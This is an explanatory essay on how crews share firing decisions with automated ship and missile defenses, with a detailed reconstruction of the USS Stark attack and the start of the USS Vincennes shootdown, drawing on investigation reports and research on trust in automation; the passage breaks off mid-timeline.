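# Operators blamed both for over-trusting and for under-trusting automated defenses

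## How an automated defense and its crew share the decision to fire

An automated defense is a weapon system that detects, classifies and can engage incoming missiles or aircraft while a crew permits, supervises or stops the engagement. Three American systems come up repeatedly below. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defense at close range. Aegis is the radar, computer and missile system on many of the US Navy's larger warships, and Patriot is the US Army's land-based air and missile defense. Under defined conditions, all three can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points this out because such weapons are often treated as a future problem. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, cites an estimate that 89 states operate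 some kind of air defense system.

Crews of automated defenses have been blamed both for failing to fire and for firing at the wrong target. The US Navy punished the captain of the USS Stark in 1987 because the ship's defenses never fired. A year later, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner and were faulted but not punished. Comparing such cases requires knowing how much of the firing decision belonged to the crew.

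### From first detection to intercept

When a ship's radar picks up something low over the water, the machine does almost all of the first steps. The radar scans the same spot repeatedly, and the computer joins the echoes into a track, a running estimate of the contact's position, speed and heading. The Aegis radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and it can handle more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). No crew could plot that many contacts by hand fast enough to be useful.

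Next, an operator or the computer labels the track as friend, unknown or hostile. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) find that Aegis and Patriot handle this step in much the same way. The computer follows preset rules, but it and the operator use much the same evidence: the contact's position and speed, its electronic emissions, and its answer to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer correctly. A correct answer is good evidence that the contact is a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because faulty equipment can also prevent a reply. In a 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, the Navy acknowledged this problem but still advised crews who were short of time to treat a contact without a correct reply as an enemy.

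The crew mostly adds context. Hawley (2017), drawing in *Patriot Wars* on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist, assigns the radar to detect and classify the object, and people to bring in outside information and apply the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may or must use its weapons. For example, a computer tracking a fast inbound object cannot take into account that an airliner left late that morning unless somebody has entered that information.

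A person or the computer then commits to fire. After launch the machine guides the missile, though a Patriot operator can still abort it in flight. Phalanx also assesses for itself whether it has destroyed the target.

The crew has very little time to take part in the decision to fire. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of a Navy training manual, gives the interval between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it as less than a minute, for missiles that fly at Mach 0.9 or at more than Mach 2. The time is short mostly because a sea-skimming missile stays below the radar's horizon until it is close. A radar antenna 20 meters above the water first has a line of sight to a missile flying at 5 meters when the missile is roughly 28 kilometers away. The missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds at Mach 0.9 and about 40 seconds at Mach 2. In that time the crew has to notice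 the track, identify it, report it, get an order and act on the order, and an interceptor needs part of the same time to fly out.

### Operating modes

Because time is short, designers let the crew choose in advance how much the machine will do alone. The settings have different names in different systems, but they fall into four types.

| Mode | What the machine does | What the crew must do for a shot | If the crew does nothing |
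|---|---|---|---|
| Off or standby | Nothing, or it watches with its weapon held back | Bring the weapon to ready, then follow the steps of another mode | No shot |
| Manual | Detects and tracks | Identify the contact, select it and fire | No shot |
| Consent required | Identifies and ranks threats, recommends a shot | Approve the shot | No shot |
| Automatic with a veto | Identifies threats and fires on any that meet preset criteria | Nothing | The weapon fires |

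Console labels can be misleading. Phalanx's "manual" mode belongs in the third row because the gun's computer identifies the threat and displays "recommend fire" before the operator shoots. Patriot's third-row mode is called "semi-automatic".

The last column matters most for blame. Hesitating is in effect a decision to hold fire in three of the modes, but a decision to fire in automatic mode. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) adapts a ten-level scale of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The two arrangements are adjacent on that scale. At level five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level six it acts unless the operator objects within a limited time.

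Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that when a system works at machine speed, a formal requirement for approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit, because the operator has time only to go along or object. The usual terms, a human "in" or "on" the loop, do not help much here because writers apply them differently. Hawley describes Patriot's consent mode as keeping the operator in the loop, whereas Bode and Watts place the same kind of arrangement, in which a program selects targets for human approval, on the loop.

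A Patriot unit can also combine modes, leaving its engagement computer in automatic and its launchers in standby. This is less safe than it looks because, as Hawley explains, bringing a launcher to ready amounts to an order to fire if the computer already holds a track that meets its criteria.

American policy does not specify which mode a crew should use. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* quotes, includes systems that fire without further input but that an operator can override. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no requirement for a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one.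 Both a consent rule and a veto can therefore satisfy the directive, so someone in the chain of command has to choose between them.

### Four outcomes

Whatever the mode, the contact either is a threat or is not, and the defense either fires or holds.

| | The defense fires | The defense holds |
|---|---|---|
| The contact is a threat | Correct engagement | Missed engagement |
| The contact is not a threat | False engagement | Correct hold |

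The table covers only the decision to fire, not whether the shots hit, so a crew can correctly fire at a real missile and still lose the ship. The right-hand column groups together every reason for withholding fire. A crew may hold because it studied the contact and judged it harmless, because it distrusted the machine, because its orders called for restraint, or because nobody was looking at the screen. From outside, a missed engagement looks the same whatever the reason.

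Given the same evidence, a crew that demands more certainty before it fires will make fewer false engagements but miss more real attacks. Setting a warning system's alarm threshold involves the same tradeoff, which is worse when attacks are rare. If one contact in 10,000 is a real attack, and an alarm catches 99 percent of attacks but also sounds for 1 percent of harmless contacts, only about one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, name neglect of the base rate (how often the real event occurs) as a common reason why automated alarms sound falsely so often that people stop heeding them.

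### Trust and reliance

The false and missed engagements in the table don't by themselves show whether a crew trusted the machine too much or too little, because trust is an attitude and firing or holding fire is an action. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, such as switching the system on, following its advice or leaving it to run. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. One of their examples fits air defense closely, that of an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but runs out of time to engage it. Similarly, a captain may have complete faith in a gun and leave it in standby because he expects no attack.

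Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also consider the specificity of trust, the degree to which it attaches to particular functions or modes rather than to the whole machine. Specificity matters for Patriot because the appropriate level of trust depends on the target and the mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step, so Hawley accepts that Patriot needs more automation against them than its consent mode provides. He also reports that early studies found the automatic mode too brittle, meaning too unreliable in ambiguous situations, for use against ordinary aircraft.

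For reliance that goes wrong, Parasuraman and Riley supply the standard pair of terms. Misuse is over-reliance: acting on the machine's output, or on its silence, when the available evidence should have prompted doubt. Disuse is under-reliance: ignoring, silencing or switching off a machine that would have helped. (They have a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a task without regard to the people left running it, and that one will be useful when the question is who else deserves blame.)

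Neither misuse nor disuse corresponds to a single cell of the table. Misuse can produce a false engagement, when a crew fires on a track that the computer has wrongly labeled hostile, or a missed one, when the crew does nothing because no alarm sounded. Kahn and colleagues call these errors of commission and of omission. Disuse can also produce a missed engagement, or a false one if a crew overlooks a correct reading on its own display and shoots. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the crew trusted the machine too much or too little.

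The same sort of person can also trust automation too much or too little, depending on how the task is arranged. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, describes experiments in which participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and had to say whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. When an automated detector gave its answer first, participants erred 27 percent of the time when the detector was wrong and 13 percent when it was right. Participants who ignored the detector should have done about equally well in both cases, provided its mistakes did not fall on the harder pictures, so the gap suggests that its answers swayed them. In other experiments, participants saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would decide a small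 reward, and 81 percent of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate still chose their own. The participants were students playing for cafeteria coupons, in conditions very different from a ship's combat center, but the results count against the idea that some crews are simply trusting and others simply skeptical.

### Four senses of blame, and the double bind

"Blame" can also mean several things. An investigator may name a crew's act or omission as a cause, meaning only that events would probably have gone differently without it. A board or court may go further and find a person at fault for falling below a standard they should have met. The service may discipline someone, with anything from a reprimand to a court-martial. Newspapers, politicians or the families of the dead may condemn a crew in public, whether or not any of the other three has happened.

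When a crew fires on a false track, its action is plainly a cause, but whether the crew is also at fault depends on what else it could have seen. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, associate negligence with operators who follow a machine without checking readily accessible contrary evidence. They do not count an error as automation bias if no such evidence was available or if the error resulted from an unreasonable workload. The public can condemn operators before anyone has done this analysis. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recalls that less than two weeks after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Expert reports later complicated that account, but it persisted.

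Let *p* be the probability that the contact is a threat, given everything the crew can find out in the time it has. If the crew fires, it makes a false engagement with probability 1 − *p*, and if it holds fire, it makes a missed engagement with probability *p*. Unless *p* is 0 or 1, either choice can be wrong, and the crew is in a double bind if it can be blamed for either error. The crew cannot avoid the choice by waiting, because when time runs out the operating mode determines whether the system fires. The commander who sets the mode hours earlier has more time but faces the same problem, because automatic mode might fire on a friend and standby might leave a threat unengaged.

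A crew in a double bind, by this definition, may well choose correctly and hear no complaint. The two errors may differ in likelihood and gravity, and the definition doesn't imply that the blame is deserved. It also doesn't settle whether a crew that could prove it reasoned carefully would be blamed less than one that guessed.

Elish's term for misplaced blame is the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure over which that person had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation. Her account of Three Mile Island shows that such operators do not always passively follow the machine. The operators there shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, because their instruments gave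 them a false picture of the water level, and critics blamed them for interfering.

Her definition depends mainly on the operator having limited control, and crews of automated defenses differ widely in how much control they have. The definition fits an operator with a few seconds and a veto button well. It fits even better if the operator was poorly trained, because Hawley holds that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. It is harder to apply to a commander who had the authority to take a working gun out of standby and hours in which to do it.

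## USS Stark, 1987: a captain punished for defenses that never fired

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles into the USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran and regularly attacked ships it believed were helping Iran. Iraq was on good terms with the United States, and both governments treated the attack as a mistake. The Stark's radar had picked up the jet eleven minutes before the missiles hit, but the crew fired no weapons and launched no decoys.

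The general in charge of US forces in the region appointed Rear Admiral Grant Sharp to investigate. Sharp's findings of fact, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released with parts blacked out, are the main source for what happened on board. Staff of the House Armed Services Committee also conducted a shorter inquiry. In a May 1988 analysis in its magazine, *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute gave more weight to Sharp's report because he had cross-examined everyone involved, while the House staff had interviewed only enlisted sailors.

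### Orders and expectations before the attack

The Stark's rules of engagement, as Sharp quotes them, gave a commander both the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect the ship against an imminent threat as well as an actual attack. They continued: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

The rules also laid out steps short of firing. The crew was to radio any potentially hostile aircraft to ask its identity and intentions, and to keep asking until they got a satisfactory answer or it was time to give a warning. If the pilot did not respond, the crew was to try to get the pilot's attention another way.

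In February, before the Stark joined the American force in the Gulf, staff officers told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Intelligence messages repeated the warning in the week of the attack. On 16 May the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, attended a briefing that covered recent Iraqi "ship attack profiles", the flight pattern of aircraft hunting for ships. Iraqi aircraft flew two more of these profiles on the morning of the 17th.

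The U.S. Naval Institute writes that "authority, however, does not equal expectation," and experience gave US crews little reason to expect an attack. The institute counts 330 such Iraqi missions in the previous nine months, in which the pilots hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship. Iraqi aircraft flew over US ships every day, and controllers aboard AWACS, the American radar planes that watched the Gulf, labeled them "strike support general" rather than hostile. The regional command worried mostly about mines and about political embarrassment, which shooting down an Iraqi plane would have caused.

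### From radar contact to impact

At about 2015 Brindel stopped in the combat information center, where the crew tracks contacts and controls the weapons, and learned that an Iraqi aircraft was heading south over the northern Gulf. He told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defense when the captain was elsewhere, to keep a close eye on it. Brindel then went to the bridge while the ship ran a full-power test of its engines. At 2055 he asked why the Stark's radar didn't show the plane, whose position another American ship, USS Coontz, kept reporting. An operator switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile setting, and at 2058 the plane appeared, about 70 miles away. By then Brindel was on his way to his cabin, and nobody told him about the contact.

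At 2101, according to the Sharp report, a petty officer began tracking the jet continuously. A minute later he told Moncrief that it would pass within four nautical miles of the ship. The jet's radar also locked on to the Stark for several seconds at about this time, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's account. At 2103, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, the petty officer asked permission to radio the standard warning. Moncrief replied, "No, wait." A congressman investigating the attack said Moncrief had dismissed this suggestion twice, according to a contemporary news story collected in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012).

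The executive officer and second in command, Lieutenant Commander Raymond Gajan, came in at 2104 to discuss administrative matters. He saw that Moncrief was busy and waited. At 2105 the jet turned toward the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away. From then on its bearing hardly changed while its range fell, the radar pattern of an aircraft coming straight at the observer, but nobody in the room noticed.

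The jet launched its first missile at 2107. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew first took for a surface contact. In the same minute, Moncrief finally noticed that the jet had turned. He ordered a radio warning and told an ensign to call the captain, who was not on the bridge or within reach of his cabin phone. Moncrief then sent the ensign to operate the weapons control console, but Gajan was sitting at it and the ensign had to ask him to get up.

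At 2108 the jet launched its second missile. When the jet was about 12 miles away, the Stark sent two radio warnings, neither in the prescribed words. A sailor ran up on deck to arm the decoy launchers. At 2109 the lookout reported an inbound missile. His report reached the bridge and a sailor in the combat information center, but not Moncrief. A fire-control radar, which aims weapons, locked on to the jet at about 10 nautical miles. Then the first missile hit. The second struck 20 to 30 seconds later, just after Brindel reached the combat information center.

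Brindel told reporters on 20 May that the crew had only a few seconds to react after the lookout saw the missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. By Sharp's times, which are rounded to the minute, the crew had about two minutes after the first launch, four after the jet turned and six after "No, wait". So Brindel's description is fair only if nothing before the sighting should have alarmed the crew.

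### The state of the defenses

The table combines findings from the Sharp report with details from the U.S. Naval Institute.

| Defense | Purpose | State during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Shoot down missiles close to the ship | In standby throughout |
| Chaff launchers | Throw up radar-reflecting clouds that decoy a missile | Armed in the last minute or so, never fired |
| Standard missiles and 76 mm gun | Engage aircraft at longer range | No order to use them |
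| .50-caliber machine guns | Last-resort fire at short range | Not loaded; the gunner was lying down |
| Fire-control radars | Aim the missiles and the gun | One in standby; the other locked on to the jet just before impact |
| Automatic detector-tracker | Pick out and follow contacts on the air-search radar | Out of order |
| Electronic warning receiver | Recognize a missile by its radar signal | Switched on, with its audible missile alarm turned off |
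| Weapons control officer's console | Assign weapons to targets | Unmanned until the last two minutes |
| Console for the Phalanx and one fire-control radar | Operate both | Unmanned from about 2050, when the operator went to the toilet |

Moncrief did not know that the Phalanx operator had left, because the man had asked only the senior technician on watch. Brindel believed that the ship was in readiness condition "yellow", but Moncrief and the ensign believed that it was in the lower condition "white", so the ensign had not set up his console for quick use. A captain who is wrong about his crew's readiness may trust the machines sensibly and still be wrong about what they will do.

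The main operator of the warning receiver had silenced its audible alarm because, he said afterward, it went off too easily and distracted him from analyzing other signals. This is the clearest case of disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. It is less clear that silencing the alarm made a difference. The receiver also showed incoming missiles as symbols on a screen, and neither of its two operators saw one. The U.S. Naval Institute considers it possible that the receiver's software misidentified the Exocets, a weakness the Navy had admitted. If so, the alarm might not have sounded even if it had been on. But the operator may also have been looking away from the screen while he answered a question from Moncrief, in which case he would have needed the sound to alert him.

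The Phalanx probably could have fired, but nobody can say it would have hit. A badly connected wire had made it fail one of its operability tests intermittently, and the fault was still there when the ship sailed. Brindel knew about the failures but did not report them up the chain, because his combat systems officer told him the gun would work in an emergency setting and because a replacement for the part they suspected was on order. The maintenance schedule called for more frequent calibration firing, but the crew had done none since 22 March because some of them wrongly believed they could do it only in approved gunnery areas. The missiles also came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire. The ship could have turned to give the gun a clear view, but it held its course.

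The U.S. Naval Institute argues that chaff might have helped even if launched very late, because it could have drawn off the second missile, which the institute blames for the casualties. Sharp's findings suggest a smaller benefit. He found that the first missile did more damage than the second, even though its warhead did not explode, because it carried its burning propellant deeper into the ship.

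### Standby or manual

Three days after the attack, Brindel said the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He added that somebody was switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Sharp report contradicts this last claim. It treats "manual" and "standby" as different settings and specifically finds that neither Moncrief nor the senior technician put the gun in its manual anti-aircraft mode. The gun stayed in standby throughout the attack.

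The two accounts fit together if Brindel was describing the ship's usual practice and Sharp the actual setting that night. Brindel had not been in the combat information center and could have assumed that the watch was following the practice. The same newspaper story has him saying that he was in the ship's command center at the time of the raid, which is also at odds with the findings, so either his first account was confused or the reporter misunderstood him. (The U.S. Naval Institute offers a further version, in which the crew put the gun in standby at 2108. Sharp's is the better supported, because he had the testimony and exhibits in front of him.)

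The difference between manual and standby matters because in manual the Phalanx still searches for threats and leaves only the firing to a person. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, unnamed officials said that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual, and that its silence troubled the investigators. The silence is less puzzling if the gun was in standby, although the U.S. Naval Institute believed that it would search for targets in that setting too.

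Brindel's worry about friendly aircraft was a reason to avoid automatic mode, but not to choose standby over manual, because in manual the gun could have warned the crew without any risk of firing on its own.

The argument against leaving the gun in automatic was also open to dispute. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that operators could program the gun to look only for objects moving at the speed of a rocket, though Pentagon officials would not discuss whether the Stark's gun could be set this way. Harry Summers, a retired Army colonel and strategist, argued in the week after the attack that Brindel would have been derelict if he had left the gun in automatic, because it would have been more likely to shoot down one of the friendly aircraft common in the region. *Stark Tragedy* (Summers, 1987) quotes Clausewitz's rule that a critic must judge a commander by what the commander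 knew and disregard the outcome. Some of the facts Summers relied on have not held up, including his belief that the Stark had warned the jet in time and had about 60 seconds to respond, but his argument about automatic mode does not depend on them.

### Distrust, misjudgment or a slack watch

Apart from the alarm, little in the evidence suggests that the crew distrusted its machines. Avoiding automatic mode in crowded airspace may have been well-calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense, if the gun could not tell a friendly plane from a missile. There are also signs of too much trust. The U.S. Naval Institute describes a crew, new to the Gulf, that adopted the veterans' belief that AWACS and its data links had the air picture covered. Brindel relied heavily on his people. *Promising Career Goes Down in Flames* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) quotes his statement to congressional investigators that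 he had never had any reason to doubt the ability of the team on watch.

Misjudgment of the threat explains much more. According to the Sharp report, Moncrief gave little or no credence to the possibility that the jet would attack, although he knew it could carry Exocets with a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. He and the others assumed that it would fly harmlessly past, no closer than 11 nautical miles. They prepared to collect data for the report they would have to file about the encounter. The radar and the data links had given them an accurate track, and everyone correctly believed that the plane was Iraqi. The mistake was the step from "Iraqi" to "harmless". (The blog Naval Gazing (2025) recounts a later version of events in which the supposed Mirage fighter was really a business jet with a Mirage cockpit fitted inside. If so, the crew had the wrong type of aircraft, but it would hardly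 have changed their reasoning.)

The record of 330 earlier missions made that step tempting. It was good evidence about an ordinary Iraqi flight on its way to look for tankers, but much weaker evidence about a jet that had locked its radar on to the ship and was due to pass within four miles. It became weaker still once the jet turned to fly straight at the ship. The crew had the information to notice this but went on treating the flight as ordinary for another two minutes.

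That misjudgment is hard to separate from slackness, since a crew that expects nothing to happen has little reason to staff every station. But some of the slackness clearly came first. The Phalanx operator left his console eight minutes before the jet appeared on the ship's radar, and the gun's calibration was already overdue when the ship sailed. Gajan's conduct is also hard to explain as a wrong estimate of the threat, because he made no estimate. He stood near Moncrief for most of the last five minutes without finding out what was happening.

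The crew probably failed to act before 2107 because it misjudged the situation, and it could do little afterward because readiness was poor. At most, distrust of automation led the crew to silence an alarm that might not have sounded anyway. The Stark is therefore a weak example of under-reliance, even though nobody switched on its automatic gun.

### The Coontz three days earlier

On 14 May an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz, which would pass tracking reports to the Stark on the 17th. When the jet came within 39 miles, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Coontz's crew radioed it to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could bear, put a Standard missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff. They fired nothing, and the jet never turned toward them.

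None of these steps could have killed anyone by mistake. The Coontz's crew prepared to fire if necessary and gave the pilot a chance to explain himself. It was not yet in a double bind because it did not have to choose between firing and holding fire. The Stark had the same opportunity when its petty officer asked to send a warning at 43 nautical miles, slightly farther out than the Coontz's call. By the time Moncrief allowed one, the jet was 12 miles away and the first missile was in the air.

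The comparison also weakens the argument that the mood in the Gulf left the Stark's crew no real choice, because the Coontz served in the same force in the same week. An unnamed Defense Department official told the Los Angeles Times that ships there were always giving warnings and identifying themselves.

But the Coontz's precautions never faced an actual attack, so they do not prove that the Stark could have prevented one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987), the Iraqi pilot's superiors told American investigators that he had been monitoring the international radio channels and had heard neither of the Stark's calls. He was relying on radar alone and apparently never saw the ship, so his attack was itself a false engagement. An earlier call might have gone unheard too. The U.S. Naval Institute thinks that he could not have ignored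 a fire-control radar pointed at him, which is plausible but untested. The House committee concluded, in a report quoted in Time's collection, that nothing the Stark did could have ruled out a hit, but that steps the crew failed to take could have made one less likely.

### Findings and punishments

Sharp was harsher in his report, which the Navy published in censored form in October 1987. He gave his opinion that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and had let the ship's readiness against air attack disintegrate until his team could not defend it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that Sharp also concluded the combat system, properly employed, could have defended the ship without its having to take the first hit. He had less to say against Gajan,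 whom he faulted for neither informing himself of the situation nor stepping in, although Gajan had written authority to direct Moncrief in an emergency or relieve him.

The Navy removed all three officers from their posts on 19 June. Sharp recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, decided in late July to hold an "admiral's mast" instead, a hearing that can impose discipline without a criminal trial. Neither man attended. Both accepted accountability in writing for the ship's lack of readiness and the inadequate measures to protect it, and Kelso gave each a letter of reprimand.

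A letter of reprimand ends an officer's career, one officer told Stars and Stripes (1987). Brindel asked to retire. Because he had been a captain only since January, he had to retire at the lower rank of commander, which cost him more than $100,000 in expected retirement pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*. Moncrief resigned without a pension after about eight years in the Navy. Gajan received a letter of admonition, a lesser penalty.

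Kelso's published reasons for leniency distinguished responsibility for the attack from responsibility for the ship's readiness. He named the Iraqi attack as the direct cause of the deaths and damage. He called the ship's readiness unsatisfactory but acknowledged that the attack was unexpected and came from a source that seemed unlikely to be hostile. He also credited both officers with heroism in saving the ship afterward. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* adds another of his reasons, that a long trial would deepen the grief of the victims' families and put the crew under further stress. The Navy punished both men on a charge of dereliction over the ship's readiness, and neither was charged with failing to shoot. If the ship had not been attacked, though, its poor readiness probably would not have ended their careers.

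On 30 May, about three weeks before it relieved Moncrief and Gajan, the Navy awarded them medals for their part in fighting the fires.

Some senior officers thought the outcome was hard on Brindel but inevitable. One admiral told the Los Angeles Times that Brindel was a very good skipper who had taken "a sucker punch". Another said that Brindel was plainly accountable and that the Navy did not need a court-martial to prove it. Both remarks reflect the naval tradition that a captain answers for everything that happens on his ship. A later section examines the legal form of that tradition.

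### Brindel's replies and the level of the inquiry

Brindel's explanation changed. On 20 May he said that the ship's defenses were fully operational and that there had been no time to use them. The Los Angeles Times reported that he later conceded "deficiencies in the watch" in a letter to two defense newspapers, but argued that the main cause was radars and electronics that "did not function as advertised".

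He had some evidence for this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy was testing a sister ship of the Stark against simulated Exocets off Puerto Rico on the day of the Coontz encounter, and its crew at times lost track of the incoming missile. Poor sensors could well explain why nobody in the Stark's combat information center detected the missiles, but not why nobody challenged the aircraft, which the Stark's crew had on radar the whole time. Brindel was also partly responsible for the faulty equipment, since he filed no formal report on either the Phalanx fault or the broken tracker.

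His complaint about the inquiry is stronger. In an interview on the day of the reprimands, he said that the investigation "didn't go high enough" and had not scrutinized his superiors. As an example, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn't Go 'High Enough'* that the full-power engine test that night had taken some of the crew's attention, and that the Atlantic Fleet permitted such training in the Gulf while the Pacific Fleet forbade it. Summers had made a broader version of the argument in May. He blamed the commanders who had let one aircraft carrier leave before its replacement arrived, which left the ships in the Gulf without air cover, and the politicians who had sent a token force there.

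The Navy's chief, Admiral Carlisle Trost, took a different view when he endorsed the Sharp report on 23 July. He wrote that its primary focus was "correctly on STARK itself" and that others were separately examining the larger questions about the chain of command. This separation left open whether senior commanders had contributed, and it allowed Kelso to discipline the ship's officers within days, before anyone had published an answer about their superiors. An inquiry limited to one ship, however fair, will find fault only on that ship. But a finding that the command had encouraged complacency would not have cleared Moncrief of blame for saying "No, wait", since the command's own rules required him to call the aircraft.

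In July 1988, after leaving the Navy, Brindel again described the pressure on commanders to show restraint. He told a reporter, whose story Time reprints, that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims in about 1985, after AWACS gave the ship false information. He said senior officials had drilled the incident into every commander in the Gulf and urged extreme restraint toward unknown aircraft. Navy officials could not immediately confirm his account.

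If it is true, Brindel had a good reason to keep the Phalanx out of automatic and to be slow to fire on an Iraqi plane. The Navy evidently saw some need for change, because it modified the rules of engagement after the attack. But restraint does not explain what went wrong on the Stark, because nobody on board decided to hold fire. Brindel was in his cabin and did not know that his ship had the jet on radar. Moncrief gave no order about weapons, and he put off a telephone call to his captain and a radio call until 2107.

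## USS Vincennes, 1988: an airliner shot down by a crew faulted but not punished

On the morning of 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had just left Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport shared by civilian and military aircraft, on a regular half-hour flight to Dubai. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them, although their Aegis system had tracked it correctly from takeoff.

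General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty to investigate. Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then added endorsements with their own opinions. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Fogarty's report and both endorsements, with most of the names blacked out. The three men agreed that nobody deserved punishment but disagreed about which of the crew's errors mattered.

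### The rules of engagement after the Stark

After the Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. According to Crowe, the revision clarified their authority to act once an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent, and stressed that they did not have to wait for the other side to shoot. In September 1987 the Joint Chiefs also issued a notice telling aircraft over the Gulf to listen on two distress frequencies, one civilian and one military, and warning that an aircraft that failed to answer a challenge might be at risk.

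The revision seems to have changed the emphasis of the rules more than the authority they gave crews. The right to fire first was not new, since the order in force on the Vincennes contained the same sentence about not intending to absorb a first attack that Sharp had quoted from the Stark's rules. The rules still required a crew to identify an aircraft positively before firing on it, unless it showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act.

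A separate directive probably mattered more that morning. It required ships to label every aircraft coming out of Iran, including airliners, "unknown assumed enemy" until they had reason to change the label. After the shootdown, Crist ordered his staff to correct the directive.

In Fogarty's opinion, the Stark was one of the considerations behind the decision to fire by the ship's captain, Will Rogers, and the thought of it was one of the human elements that investigators had to take into account. His findings of fact list sixteen indicators that Rogers himself recalled, such as the recent move of F-14s to Bandar Abbas and warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend, but the Stark is not among them. The captain of an American warship in the Gulf would probably have thought about the Stark, but the released report cites no testimony from Rogers that he did.

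### From takeoff to impact

The Vincennes was already in a gunfight when the airliner took off. At about 0915 an Iranian gunboat had fired near the ship's helicopter. Rogers headed for the boats at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, and at 0943 both ships opened fire on boats that had turned toward them. (These are the ship's times, three hours ahead of those in the report.)

Flight 655 left four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The Aegis radar picked it up over the runway, 47 nautical miles from the ship, and an operator labeled it an assumed enemy, as the directive required. The plane was answering IFF queries in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The crew checked a list of airline flights but did not find this one. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, attributes the oversight partly to the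 dark room, the late departure and a difference in time zones.

The crew began sending radio warnings at 0949. At about 0950, the identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, on a separate IFF display. The code was 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers used. Several people also believed the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14, but the staff there denied it. Around then, a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and equipment fell off desks in the combat information center.

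Rogers had placed his best air-warfare officer beside him as an adviser. At 0951 the adviser radioed the task force commander that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship would engage it at 20 miles unless it turned. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. An officer behind Rogers jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment.

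When the plane reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Fogarty concluded that the ranges and altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about 0953:45, when the plane was 15 miles away. Then a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, began to report that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 0954:05. The missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 0954:43, when it was eight miles away and still climbing.

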